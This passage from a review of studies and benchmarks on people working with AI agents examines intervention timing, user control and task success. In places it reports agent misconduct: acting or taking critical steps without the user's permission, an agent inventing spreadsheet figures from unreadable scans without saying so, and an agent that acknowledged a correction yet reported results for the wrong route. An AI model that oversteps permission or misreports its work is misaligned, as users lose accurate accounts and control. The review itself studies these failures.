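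The participants were in their twenties, and nearly all used AI several times a day. They received $10 for 60 to 90 minutes of work. They could attempt a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the dataset probably overstates how well the pair would do on a first try.

People intervened to correct the agent's mistakes and to impose their own preferences. A stronger model should need fewer corrections, but it can do less about preferences, because it can't determine which toothpaste someone likes without that person's input or a record of their past purchases.

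The CowCorpus team sorted participants into four styles. Hands-off supervisors never intervened. Hands-on overseers watched more closely and stepped in to correct the agent, while collaborators shared the work of solving the task. The fourth group tended to take the task over completely. These differences affect how far CowPilot's 95% success rate applies to other people, because it came from three attentive users who were there to make corrections. For a hands-off user, copilot mode gives the same success rate as fully autonomous mode, because the user never corrects the agent.

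CowCorpus also includes timing data, which the first test lacked. In the 117-second sessions described earlier, which covered the standard tasks, human actions took 20% of the time. On tasks people chose themselves, human actions took 13.8 seconds and the agent's took 71.7, so the human share was 16%. People therefore spent most of each session waiting for the model. An agent step on the standard tasks took about 13 seconds. If the agent in the CowPilot test had worked at that pace, working with it would have saved time only for someone who needed more than 9.5 seconds per step by hand.

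Participants gave an average rating of 4.05 on a seven-point scale, almost exactly neutral, when asked whether they finished faster with CowPilot than they would have without it.

The step totals reported for CowCorpus do not match its per-task averages, and the appendix does not reconcile them. The totals, 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps, work out to 10.6 steps per trajectory, 3.7 of them human. The standard tasks, which make up half of the dataset, averaged 8.7 steps, 1.6 of them human. For the totals to be right, the other half would have needed 5.8 human steps per task. People spent an average of only 13.8 seconds acting on each of those tasks, so each step would have taken 2.4 seconds, compared with 15 seconds on the standard tasks. Discarded attempts may account for some of the difference. Until the team explains it, the human share of steps could be anywhere from less than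 a fifth to more than a third.

### Predicting when a person will step in

If an agent could tell when its user was about to intervene, it could stop and ask at that moment, so the user would not have to watch it. The CowCorpus team trained models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene, using the session history, a screenshot, and a text outline of the page. They reported that this training improved prediction accuracy by 61.4% to 63.4% over the same models without it.

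That gain means much less than it appears to, because a program that never predicts an intervention would achieve it too. People intervened at only 14.7% of the steps in the test, so such a program would be right 85.3% of the time. The best trained model, a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 27B, had the same accuracy. Untrained Gemma scored only 23.9% because it predicted an intervention at almost every step. The reported improvement is the difference between the two Gemma scores in percentage points.

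The published rates fit a test of 251 steps with 37 interventions, so we can calculate how many alarms each model raised and how many were correct.

| Predictor | Step accuracy | Alarms | Interventions caught, of 37 | F1 | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.853 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always ask | 0.147 | 251 | 37 | 0.257 | 0.151 |
| Gemma 27B, untrained | 0.239 | 221 | 34 | 0.264 | 0.187 |
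| Gemma 27B, trained | 0.853 | 16 | 8 | 0.302 | 0.303 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.681 | 67 | 12 | 0.231 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 0.641 | 95 | 21 | 0.318 | 0.243 |

Trained Gemma raised 16 alarms, eight right and eight false, so the gains and losses cancelled out and its accuracy was the same as if it had never asked. F1 and the timing score are more informative here because never asking scores zero on both. F1 combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of interventions caught, and it is high only if both are. The timing score gives less credit for an alarm that comes too early or at the wrong moment.

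By these measures, training helped only a little. Gemma's timing score was barely higher than that of Claude 4 Sonnet, a general model from May 2025 with no special training, and one configuration of Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher F1. Trained Gemma's clearest advantage was that it interrupted the user needlessly 47 fewer times than Claude, though it missed four more interventions. Claude would be the better choice only if missing an intervention did more harm than about 12 needless interruptions. That could be true for a purchase, but is unlikely when the agent is browsing for information.

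Asking the general models to reason before answering made their timing worse. Claude's timing score fell from 0.293 to 0.164 and Gemini's from 0.262 to 0.237. The CowCorpus team suggests that people often intervene on impulse, and that a model looking for a logical justification tends to predict the intervention too late. Tailoring a smaller model to each style of user generally improved its predictions for that style. The exception was the takeover group, whose data contained only 11 interventions in 131 steps. The model trained on hands-on users did better for that group than the one tailored to it.

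This kind of training is also limited because the models learn when people did intervene, not when they should have. If a participant overlooked a wrong click, the record marks that step as one where the agent should carry on.

### PlowPilot: asking only when the user is likely to object

The team then put the predictor into a browser extension called PlowPilot. It uses the same agent as CowPilot to carry out tasks, but prompts the user only when the predictor flags a likely intervention, so the user can look away between prompts.

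The main result is a 36.8% rise in user ratings among 16 people, four of whom had taken part in the original study. Those four repeated the original procedure of ten standard tasks and ten of their own, using a predictor tailored to their style. Their ratings rose an average of 26.5% across six questions about effort, control, speed and how well the agent followed their preferences. They gave an average of 5.25 when asked whether they finished faster than they would have alone, compared with 4.05 from all 20 participants in the first study. They gave 5.75 for how well PlowPilot avoided needless interruptions.

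Only those four had earlier ratings of their own to compare. They were the only ones who replied out of 20 invited, so they may have liked the first version more than the others did. They also had more practice by the second round. More importantly, the study did not compare task success. An agent that rarely interrupts will seem pleasant and fast to use even if it makes more mistakes, and PlowPilot's predictor missed most interventions when the team tested it on recorded sessions. The ratings show that people prefer being asked occasionally to watching constantly, but not whether they got more tasks right, or even as many.

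### What web agents can now do alone

All of these studies used GPT-4o or a weaker model for browsing. Agents have improved so much since then that the 47-point gap between the agent alone and the human-agent pair is out of date, at least for short tasks.

Online-Mind2Web, one of the most widely used tests of agents on live websites, has 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. OSU NLP's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* groups them by the number of steps a person needs. When *An Illusion of Progress?* introduced the benchmark in April 2025, OpenAI's Operator did best of the six agents tested, completing 61% of the tasks. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 92.8% for the model working from screenshots alone. Lu, Xu and colleagues, in *Webwright*, reached 86.7% with the same model in spring 2026 by letting it write programs that control the browser. Their system scored 88.1% on medium-length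 tasks, which take a person six to ten steps. CowPilot's tasks were about that long, since its users averaged 9.93 steps by hand.

These scores are less precise than they look. An automatic judge marks most of the runs, and OSU NLP found that it agrees with human judges 85.7% of the time. Scores also depend on the software around the model. When Lu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 from screenshots, it scored lower than in their own system, and therefore well below the 92.8% that OpenAI reported for the screenshot approach. Princeton's leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*, lists GPT-5, from August 2025, at 42% with one agent program and 32% with another.

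The closest match to CowPilot's test is WebArena-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark that supplied CowPilot's 27 tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on WebArena-Verified in March 2026. According to the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), the specialized web agent NorthCUA-Pro reached 73.9% in November, with 84% on forum tasks and 83% on running an online store.

Longer and more varied tasks are still hard. *Odysseys* (2026) collects 200 tasks based on real browsing sessions, such as planning a trip across several services, because top models had nearly solved the usual short, single-site tasks. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) covers a broader range of work, including design, analytics and business operations. *EverydayBench* (2026) sets 77 tasks on the live web and judges the finished result, checking claims against the pages the agent cites.

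| Test | Agent | Date | Unaided score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CowPilot's 27 WebArena tasks | GPT-4o | January 2025 | 48% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Operator | April 2025 | 61% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5.4, two different setups | Spring 2026 | 87% and 93% |
| WebArena-Verified | NorthCUA-Pro | November 2026 | 74% |
| Odysseys | GPT-5.4 in Webwright | Spring 2026 | 60% |
| WebArena-Pro | GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 (tied) | November 2026 | 62% |
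| EverydayBench | Best of 23 configurations | November 2026 | 55% |

The agents in these tests worked alone, so their scores show how much a person could add, but not how much a person would add. If an agent now completes 74% of tasks like CowPilot's, a partner who raises the total to 95% adds 21 points instead of 47. On the short live-site tasks, even a perfect partner could add only 7 to 13 points. As the error-correction formula predicts, a person working with a stronger agent has fewer mistakes to fix and more correct steps to spoil. GPT-5.4's scores on the live-site tasks are also close to the 89% that CowPilot's users achieved by hand, although on different tasks, so the person may no longer be the stronger partner.

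Benchmarks define success in advance, so they probably understate how much a person helps by supplying unstated preferences, which caused some of the interventions in CowCorpus. An agent that scores 93% on such tests can still buy a toothpaste the user doesn't want.

Long tasks leave the most room for human help, but they also take the longest to watch. Webwright averaged 76 steps per task on Odysseys. With a five-second window before each step, a CowPilot user would spend more than six minutes on the windows alone. Agents are getting faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported in September 2026 that the new model and updated software completed web tasks 1.9 times as fast as the previous version. But the same announcement gives about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of longer computer work, and that is longer than most people would watch an agent.

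Newer agents are also harder for a user to follow. CowPilot could highlight the next button because its agent clicked one thing at a time. In Webwright, a single step can be a short program that fills in a whole form or opens several browser sessions at once. The user would have to read code to know what was about to happen, though Lu and colleagues kept logs and screenshots of each run that a person could check afterwards.

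Even a user who watches the browser carefully would miss some of the remaining errors. The best agents on EverydayBench lost points most often for claims that the cited page did not fully support. Every click leading to such a claim may have been correct, so the user has to open the cited page and compare it with what the agent wrote to catch the error.

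## User studies of shared work beyond the browser

A travel plan or research proposal is harder to judge than a web agent's purchase, because it can follow every written instruction and still not be what the person wanted. Studies of agents on this kind of work therefore often use ratings of the result's quality, sometimes given by the person who helped produce it.

### Working at the same time

CowPilot's user and agent take turns, but *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) gives them a shared workspace in which either can act at any moment. The person can edit a travel plan while the agent searches for flights, or send three messages in a row without waiting for a reply. The agent has its usual tools plus two extra actions, sending a message and waiting. Because it can't glance at the screen as a person does, the software notifies it when the shared document changes, when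 a message arrives, or when nothing has happened for a while. The best version of the agent first decides whether to work, write to its partner or wait, then chooses a specific action.

Shao and colleagues tested this with 99 people and GPT-4o. The participants planned trips, analysed tables of data, or wrote a paper's "related work" section, which surveys earlier research. Each task had 50 sessions. Each person then compared the joint result with one that a fully autonomous agent had produced from the same opening request.

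| Task | Joint result won | 95% interval | Satisfaction with the process (1 to 5) | User actions made directly in the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86% | 76% to 96% | 3.78 | 24% |
| Data analysis | 74% | 62% to 86% | 4.06 | 21% |
| Related work | 66% | 53% to 79% | 3.06 | 32% |

(The last column divides by the user's own actions, including messages, so it is not the human step share.)

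The joint result won clearly on all three tasks, but the comparison favoured it. The autonomous agent had only the opening request, while the pair could add preferences along the way. The judges had also helped make the joint result, and people may prefer a plan they worked on. Nobody did the tasks without an agent, so the study can't show whether the agent helped the person.

Working with the agent also took effort, with an average session containing about 42 actions and more than 500 words of messages from the person and agent combined. In data analysis, the agent wrote and ran most of the code while people thought of new questions to ask. People writing related-work sections had firm views on how to organise the literature and often had to direct the agent step by step, which may explain why they were the least satisfied.

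Shao and colleagues also ran a larger comparison in which GPT-4o played the user. This simulated user held information that the agent lacked, such as a budget limit, and the pair had 30 steps to finish. They scored quality only on finished work, and by that measure the agent that decided when to work, message the user or wait beat the autonomous agent in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task. But the pairs finished less often in nine of the 12, and if unfinished work counts as zero, they come out ahead in only five. With GPT-4o on travel planning, for example, average quality rose from 0.59 to 0.67, but the share of plans finished fell from 87% to 74%, so the overall score dropped from 0.52 to 0.49.

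Real users finished every task, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the users' persistence. The real pairs may therefore have needed more human effort to finish some of the work that simulated pairs left undone.

Shao and colleagues hired 20 professionals for each of two tasks, travel planning and data analysis, to test whether the freedom to act at any time mattered. Each person worked first in a version with strict turns and then in the free version. On both tasks, 70% preferred the free version. Satisfaction rose from 3.55 to 3.95 for travel planning and from 3.55 to 4.25 for data analysis, but ratings of the finished work barely changed (from 0.81 to 0.84 and from 0.79 to 0.81, respectively). The fixed order weakens the comparison, because everyone had more practice by the time they reached the free version. Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) saw this practice effect while piloting the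 study of research proposals in *Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?*. Their participants grew more productive as they learned the system and tended to prefer the ideas they produced later, so the team switched to giving each person only one version.

Shao and colleagues then read 150 of the real sessions and recorded what went wrong. They found communication failures in 65%, and failures to keep track of the state of the task or the collaboration in 40%. In 33% of sessions the agent gave no progress updates or did not say when it had finished, and in 29% it acted without first telling the user or checking with them. It took a critical step without permission in 18%, and failed to ask about an unclear request in 11%. Agents therefore failed to tell users what they were doing more often than they failed to ask a necessary question. Some of this is easy to fix in the software, for instance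 by showing the agent's actions as they happen, although the user then has to read them.

### Taking over, or waiting for the agent to ask

The CowCorpus team trained models to predict when a user would step in. *ProSoftArena*, a benchmark released in January 2026, instead gives the agent a command for requesting help. When the agent uses it, a human expert carries out the requested action and the agent continues. In a second mode, the expert watches throughout, takes over after a serious error, and then hands control back.

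The full benchmark covers 13 professional programs, including Photoshop and AutoCAD, but the tests with human help used only VSCode, a code editor. First-level tasks use a single function of a program. Second-level tasks need a series of operations within one program, and gave these results:

| Model | Mode | Success | Steps | Interventions per task | Person acting (seconds per task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
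| Qwen2.5-VL | Alone | 6.7% | 44.6 | n/a | n/a |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Expert takes over | 66.7% | 12.5 | 3.9 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Agent asks | 13.3% | 42.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | Alone | 26.7% | 34.2 | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-5 | Expert takes over | 73.3% | 19.8 | 2.9 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5 | Agent asks | 33.3% | 32.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 |

Both models date from 2025. The percentages are consistent with a test of 15 tasks, in which takeover raised Qwen2.5-VL's successes from one to ten and GPT-5's from four to eleven. Letting the agent ask added one success for each model, which could be chance.

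The agents rarely asked for input. Qwen2.5-VL made about three requests in 15 tasks. Neither model made any on the first-level tasks, although GPT-5 failed 44% of them and Qwen2.5-VL failed 61%. This matches Gulati and colleagues' finding that models often fail to ask for information they need.

The agents' few requests for help may still have been an efficient use of the expert's time. Across all 15 tasks, they took a total of about 40 seconds of it, with one extra success. Takeover required about 100 seconds of human action for each extra success, and someone also had to watch the whole run. If the one extra success from agent-initiated help was not due to chance, the problem was that the agents asked too rarely.

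Takeover looks less efficient when compared with the time an expert needs without an agent. Across the benchmark, experts took an average of 83 seconds to do second-level tasks by hand. If the VSCode tasks were typical, an expert helping Qwen2.5-VL spent three quarters as long acting, not counting time spent watching the agent. On first-level tasks, takeover raised both models' success rates to 100%, but the expert acted for 16 seconds with GPT-5 and 21 with Qwen2.5-VL. The average first-level task takes 15 seconds by hand, so the agent probably saved no time.

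The drop from 44.6 steps to 12.5 may also overstate the saving, because the lower count probably leaves out the expert's own steps. Experts working by hand took about four seconds per step. At that rate, 62 seconds of human action is roughly 15 steps, more than the 12.5 reported for the entire task.

### When the agent leads

Designers can also build the requests into the workflow instead of relying on the agent to detect that it is stuck. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o run the whole job and call on the person much as it would call a search engine. Before the session, each participant filled in a questionnaire about their skills, preferences and private information, and the decisions they wanted to make themselves. The agent split the task into parts and did most of them itself. It turned to the person when a part needed human creativity or judgment, information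 only that person had, or their authorisation.

Sixteen people planned trips and another 16 wrote story outlines. Each person worked for 15 minutes with this system and 15 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant that had the same model and tools but left the person in charge. Half used this system first.

| Measure | Person leads | Agent leads |
|---|---|---|
| Travel plan accuracy | 72.7% | 86.7% |
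| Story quality, scored by a language model | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| Mental effort in story writing | 87.9 | 70.6 |

Twenty independent raters also preferred the agent-led stories. Mental effort fell for travel planning too, but the drop was not statistically significant. Participants said that in the chat version they had to keep writing prompts and checking the output, which one called a "management burden". In the agent-led version, requests came mostly when there was a real choice to make, such as between cost and comfort.

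Tang and colleagues designed the system in response to Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that pairs do worse than the AI alone when the AI is the stronger partner. They argue that people in such pairs lose time and quality by coordinating work that the AI could organise better. Their experiment supports part of this argument, since the same people and the same model did better when the model did the organising. But GPT-4o was never tested alone, so we can't tell whether the pairs still did worse than the model would have by itself.

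The agent-led system also differed in manner, because its instructions told it to be encouraging, show empathy and use humour and emoji. Those instructions could easily explain why participants found it warmer and more like a partner, but they are less likely to explain the more accurate travel plans. Tang and colleagues concentrate on the significant results from a long set of questionnaires, which probably makes the system's advantage look more uniform than it was.

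Some participants felt "carried along" by the agent's guidance. Tang and colleagues suggest adding brief checkpoints where the user can change direction, although each checkpoint would hand some of the coordination back to the user.

### More control, similar effort

How many such openings a person needs was the subject of the research-proposal study. Liu and colleagues gave 54 researchers, mostly PhD students, a system in which GPT-4.1 suggested ideas and wrote the proposal while Claude 3.7 Sonnet criticised it. The researchers worked for 35 to 40 minutes on topics in their own fields, each with one of three levels of control:

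- With low control, they supplied keywords and chose and edited an initial idea. The agents did the rest.
- With medium control, they could also choose the literature, ask for changes to a section and select improvements from a list, but they could not edit the text.
- With intensive control, they could edit anything, ask for changes to a highlighted passage and respond to individual criticisms.

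Liu and colleagues excluded three people with extreme ratings, which left 17 in each group. On average, participants rated the system's support for creativity at 59.7 out of 100 with low control, 53.1 with medium and 63.2 with intensive. Workload was nearly identical across the three levels, at 50.4, 52.6 and 51.6.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the medium version had enough controls to be a burden but too few to be useful. That is plausible, but neither difference was statistically significant. Even the largest gap in creativity support, ten points between medium and intensive, has a 95% interval of roughly −4 to +24. The team had calculated that they would need 160 participants to detect a medium-sized effect. The study gives no good evidence that more control helps, or that a medium amount is worst. The team also didn't score the proposals, so a version that people found less supportive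 could still have produced better ones.

The logs and interviews give clearer evidence of where the effort went. People with low control asked for a whole new proposal about 12 times an hour, twice as often as the others, because they had no other way to revise one. At every level of control, participants spent less effort on writing and coming up with ideas, and more on checking citations, methods and feasibility. Checking was hardest when the agent went beyond what they knew. One student could not tell whether the network analysis it proposed would suit the research question.

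Finer controls also created extra work. Another student highlighted a sentence and asked for more detail, and the agent replaced the entire paragraph, losing information. In Collaborative Gym, the related-work writers made the largest share of their actions directly in the workspace and were also the least satisfied. People may use the controls both because they want a say in the work and because the agent keeps making mistakes.

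More control also did not reliably make people feel that the proposal was theirs. Of the 51 researchers, 27 called the result co-created, 16 called it the AI's work and eight called it their own. One person with intensive control gave the AI 80% of the credit because it had supplied the technical details, while another with low control claimed 90% of the idea. Their answers depended more on whether they valued the original idea or the execution than on the controls they had. Ownership matters in practice because researchers will have to defend the proposal to others.

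### Splitting a job by step

If a person and an agent can divide a job, they need not share control of every part. To divide it sensibly, people need to know which parts each does well, so Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded human workers and agents doing the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design for *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*. They hired 48 freelancers and ran four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Software grouped the recorded clicks, keystrokes and commands into stages, such as formatting a data sheet, and a language model matched the human stages to the agents'. The researchers then corrected the matches by hand.

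At this level, people and agents shared 83% of their stages, almost always in the same order, but they worked with different tools. Agents wrote code 93.8% of the time, even to make slides and logos, while people mostly used visual tools such as Excel and PowerPoint. Taking over halfway through a stage is therefore awkward, because a person who wants to move a picture on a slide may find a half-written script. Handing over between stages avoids this problem, since each side can finish a file with its own tools and pass it on.

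The agents took 88% less time than people on tasks that both completed, but their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. They had particular trouble with images. One agent, asked to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet, could not read the bills and made up plausible numbers without saying so. An observer would have had trouble knowing when to step in, because the agent tended to repeat the instruction when describing its work while doing something else.

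Wang and colleagues suggest giving agents the stages that a program can do reliably, such as cleaning a spreadsheet, and leaving people the stages that depend on seeing. They tried such a split on data-analysis work that Manus had failed because it got stuck finding the right files. After a person gathered the files, Manus produced a correct spreadsheet 68.7% faster than a person working alone. This is close to a best case because the researchers already knew from the failed attempt where the agent would get stuck. In ordinary use, somebody has to find that out first, perhaps by watching the agent fail.

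About a quarter of the 48 freelancers chose to use AI. Three quarters of those used it for a single step and worked 24.3% faster than people without AI. The rest gave it the whole task and were 17.7% slower than people without AI because they had to check and debug its output. These percentages rest on very few people, about nine in the first group and three in the second. The freelancers also chose how to use AI, and Wang and colleagues note that people with less expertise may be more likely to delegate the whole task. The slowdown might therefore reflect differences in expertise as much as the effect of delegating.

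### Beyond a single session

Small studies like these let researchers follow each exchange and then ask people about it. Liu and colleagues learned this way that their participants were checking citations instead of writing, which they could not have learned from the workload scores alone. But the study conditions also encourage people to pay attention. In ProSoftArena, the expert's job was to watch the agent, and Liu and colleagues' participants shared their screens with the researchers while they worked. Someone in an office with other work waiting may look away for longer or accept a draft sooner.

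A single session is also too short to show some of the effects participants expected. One research scientist worried that experts' skills would erode without their noticing. Another said the system made it so easy to come up with proposals that they could never carry them all out. The proposals had not been tested in practice when the interviews took place, and one PhD student said a promising idea can be "a completely different story once you start working in the lab".

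## Experiments with simulated humans: changing the amount of help

To find out how much help an agent needs, researchers have to repeat the same tasks while changing only the help. This is hard to do with people because they remember tasks from earlier attempts, which may have biased the CowPilot comparison. They also can't deliver the same correction 60% of the way through 165 different tasks. Researchers therefore often have a language model play the user, as in part of the Collaborative Gym study. A fixed rule can also handle some of the user's role, for example by sending a prewritten message at a set point. A simulated user can start each run with no memory of earlier ones, and researchers can vary what information it has, when it sends a message and which actions it can veto.

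### A more capable partner or a better-informed one

Magentic-UI is an open-source research system from Microsoft that lets a person take part at several points. In co-planning, the agent asks about anything unclear in the request, then writes a plan as a list of plain-language steps. The user can edit or comment on the steps, and nothing runs until they accept the plan. Shared execution ("co-tasking") works like copilot mode, but the agent can also ask the user for help, although it is instructed to try everything else first. An action guard holds risky actions until the user approves them. Developers label each type of action by whether it can be undone. Scrolling always goes ahead, and uploading a file always needs approval. The effect of a click varies, so a language model decides whether the agent should ask first.

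*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested its system with two simulated users on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing, reading files and calculating. The tests ran in April and May 2025, with GPT-4o controlling the agents. One simulated user was o4-mini, which is stronger than GPT-4o on many tasks. The other was GPT-4o with a human-written solution to each question. Both commented on the plan, answered requests for help and supplied a final answer if the agents produced none.

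| Simulated user | Correct answers | Tasks where the agent asked for help | Requests in those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | n/a | n/a |
| Stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Same model, with a written solution | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

As in ProSoftArena, the agents seldom asked for help. With the stronger model as the simulated user, they got 20 more answers right than they did alone, but they asked for help on only seven tasks. At least 13 of the extra correct answers must therefore have come from comments on the plan, final answers that the simulated user supplied, or chance.

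This version of the test mostly measures the benefit of adding a better model, which doesn't require a person. When Mozannar and colleagues ran the agents on o4-mini with no user, the agents scored 42.5% on GAIA's separate test set. The questions were different, but upgrading the agents may have helped about as much as giving them a smarter partner.

The version with written solutions better isolates the effect of information, because the same model played both parts. However, the solutions often contained the answer. Mozannar and colleagues instructed the simulated user to give only indirect guidance, but it still revealed the answer in 6% of the tasks that the agents finished. In another 18%, or about 29 tasks, the simulated user supplied the final answer. In the worst case, these revealed and supplied answers could explain the entire gain of 35 tasks.

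Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can also step in without being asked. This would hold only if the real user knew as much as the simulated one, which had a worked solution. Few people who give an agent a research question have one.

### Giving the user more say

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, varied the user's authority as well as their information. Their benchmark has 397 tasks in retail, telecoms, air travel, coding, research and bargaining, and uses a scale of five levels of human agency:

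- A1, full automation: the agent works alone.
- A2, minimal input: the agent runs the task and consults the person at a few key points.
- A3, equal partnership: the two work back and forth.
- A4, agent-assisted: the person leads and the agent helps.
- A5, human-driven: the person is involved continuously, with the agent on call.

Wu and colleagues tested A1, A3 and A4. The tested versions were narrower than their names suggest. At A3, the simulated user replied when the agent asked for information, a review or approval, but did not step in unasked. At A4, it also sent one prewritten message at a fixed turn, and the agent had instructions to give such messages high priority. These were the results with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, as the agent:

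| Tasks | Success at A1 | Success at A3 | Success at A4 | Tasks gained from A3 to A4 | Tasks lost from A3 to A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research (30) | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% | 8 | 7 |
| Coding (115) | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% | 19 | 6 |

The unprompted message clearly helped with coding. In research, eight tasks succeeded only with the message and seven only without it, for a net gain of one. A language model reviewed the failures and attributed six of the seven research losses to the message arriving too early, and most of the coding losses to redundant or distracting information.

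The jump from 13.3% to 66.7% is the largest in the benchmark. Of the five models tested as agents, only GPT-4.1 and its smaller version succeeded more often on the research tasks at A3 than at A1; Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B did not. Averaged over all models and domains, A3 raised success by 8.4 points. The tasks favoured human involvement, because the selection criteria excluded any that an agent could complete just as well without a person.

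GPT-4.1 also played the user and judged many of the results, which could have favoured agents from its own family. Wu and colleagues checked part of this by changing the simulated user on 60 tasks. The GPT-4.1 agent gained 12 points with GPT-4.1 as its user and 25 with DeepSeek-V3, so the size of the gain depended on the user, but the agent still benefited when the user was a different model. GPT-4.1 remained the judge throughout, so this check did not test for bias in the judging.

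More human involvement did not always produce more success, because help is useful only if the agent asks for it and can act on it. Claude Sonnet 4 completed most of its research proposals with little consultation, and none passed. When Llama worked on coding tasks, the simulated user took 41% of the steps, but the success rate stayed at 1.7%.

The human effort behind the research gains is harder to determine because Wu and colleagues report two different figures for A3. They report the human share of steps as 7% for A3 and 14% for A4 in their comparison of levels, but as 20% for A3 in their main results, with the same model and set of tasks.

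They also separated three kinds of help: clarification before the agent commits itself, feedback on work it has produced, and control over whether an action goes ahead. On 35 tasks that required authorisation, the agent avoided unauthorised actions 51% of the time with clarification alone, 54% with feedback alone and 100% with control alone. Clarification worked best when the agent lacked facts, and feedback when the work needed checking. In five of the six types of task, the best single kind of help beat all three together, although some gaps were as small as one task.

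### Asking after a set number of failures

A designer who doesn't trust the agent to ask for help at the right time can set a fixed rule that makes it ask after repeated failures. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) used such a rule in the video game Minecraft. The ten helpers were real people who had played the game before.

The agent splits a goal, such as crafting a stone pickaxe, into smaller tasks. If a task takes too many steps, it counts as a failure and the agent tries again. When consecutive failures exceed a threshold, the agent asks the expert for help. A low threshold brings help early, and an infinite one makes the agent fully autonomous. Often the agent is missing just one fact, such as that it needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone or that the easiest way to find stone is to dig down.

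On the stone-pickaxe task, raising the threshold from one to three cut human participation from nearly 30% of the running time to 10%. Above three, the success rate dropped sharply. The person's time levelled off at 50 to 60 seconds however high the threshold went, because someone still had to work out what the agent had misunderstood. On the shorter task of making a wooden sword, the success rate stayed at 100% until the threshold passed five. Wang and colleagues chose a threshold of three for their main tests, where the agent completed 82% of hard tasks with help and 10% alone, and 96% of medium tasks with help and 64% alone.

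The way the agent asked for help also mattered. In a simpler version, the expert read the agent's log and wrote advice, which took 310 seconds per hard task, and 68% of the tasks succeeded. In the full version, a second language model asked follow-up questions and turned the replies into a plan. That cut the expert's time to 79 seconds and raised success to 82%.

Those 79 seconds cover reading and replying, but not waiting. A hard task took 21 minutes on average, and the expert had to be available when the agent got stuck. Nobody did the tasks without the agent, so we can't tell whether helping took less time than playing the game by hand.

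A failure count also can't detect an agent that has misunderstood the request but completes every step on the first try.

### When the user changes the request

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, studied how agents respond when the user notices and corrects such a problem. They rewrote 165 web tasks so that the opening request lacked a detail, contained a mistake or included an unwanted condition. A prewritten message then corrected the request, usually 60% of the way through the steps the agent had taken on the opening request. The table uses their counts of successes and failures to compare runs with and without the message for two models from 2025.

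| Message from the user | Claude Opus 4.5 without it | Claude Opus 4.5 with it | DeepSeek-V3.1 without it | DeepSeek-V3.1 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a missing detail | 13% | 55% | 12% | 30% |
| Corrects a mistake | 2% | 54% | 2% | 26% |
| Removes a condition | 30% | 52% | 16% | 30% |

Scores without the message were low partly because the agent was graded on a request it never received. A more useful comparison would give the agent the correct request from the start. Without one, Zou and colleagues can't tell how many of the remaining failures came from the interruption rather than the difficulty of the tasks. They also required every message to be necessary for the right answer, but Opus got 30% of the tasks right without learning that a condition no longer applied, so some of those conditions probably made no difference.

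In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user changed the starting point. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the form, then reported times for the wrong journey. A user who read only the acknowledgement would have thought the agent had followed the correction. In the successful run, the agent updated the starting point in the form and recalculated both routes.

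Zou and colleagues conclude that late interruptions do more harm to weaker models. When the interruption added to the task, Opus's success rate rose from 47% if the message came 20% of the way through to 57% if it came 80% of the way through, while DeepSeek's fell from 30% to 24%. The evidence for Claude Haiku 4.5 is unreliable because its results in the timing table at 40%, 60% and 80% are identical to DeepSeek's on every website. This looks like a copying error, especially since the main results give Haiku 38% at the 60% point and the timing table gives 28%.

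Opus did well with late messages, but Gulati and colleagues concluded that clarification after the midpoint can leave an agent worse off than no clarification. Opus may have had more opportunity to recover. Zou and colleagues' agents could take up to 30 more actions after the message, and a wrong entry in a route planner is easy to change.

### Whether agents notice what is missing

If the user never corrects an omission, the agent has to notice it. Even carefully written instructions have gaps. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, identifies underspecified instructions in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, although that benchmark's authors had written and reviewed the instructions. *ClarEval* (2026) reports that most of the eleven coding agents it evaluated lacked systematic skills for clarifying ambiguous requests.

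Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, ran a much larger test in October. They wrote complete instructions for 48 practical computer tasks, then made six worse versions of each that left the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted every version with four harnesses, the software that gives a model its context and carries out its tool calls. With three attempts at each combination, there were 20,160 runs.

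An agent succeeded only if it completed the task and kept to the original constraints, including any that the shortened instructions no longer mentioned. The effects depended on what was unclear:

| What was unclear | Example | Main effect, compared with complete instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A request for a line count becomes a request for a suitable summary | Completion fell by 57 points |
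| Context | A request for a sales report no longer names the authoritative source | The agent processed about 67,000 more tokens (units of text) per run, without succeeding more often |
| Constraints | A scheduling request no longer says what the agent must not access | Completion fell by 2 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 |

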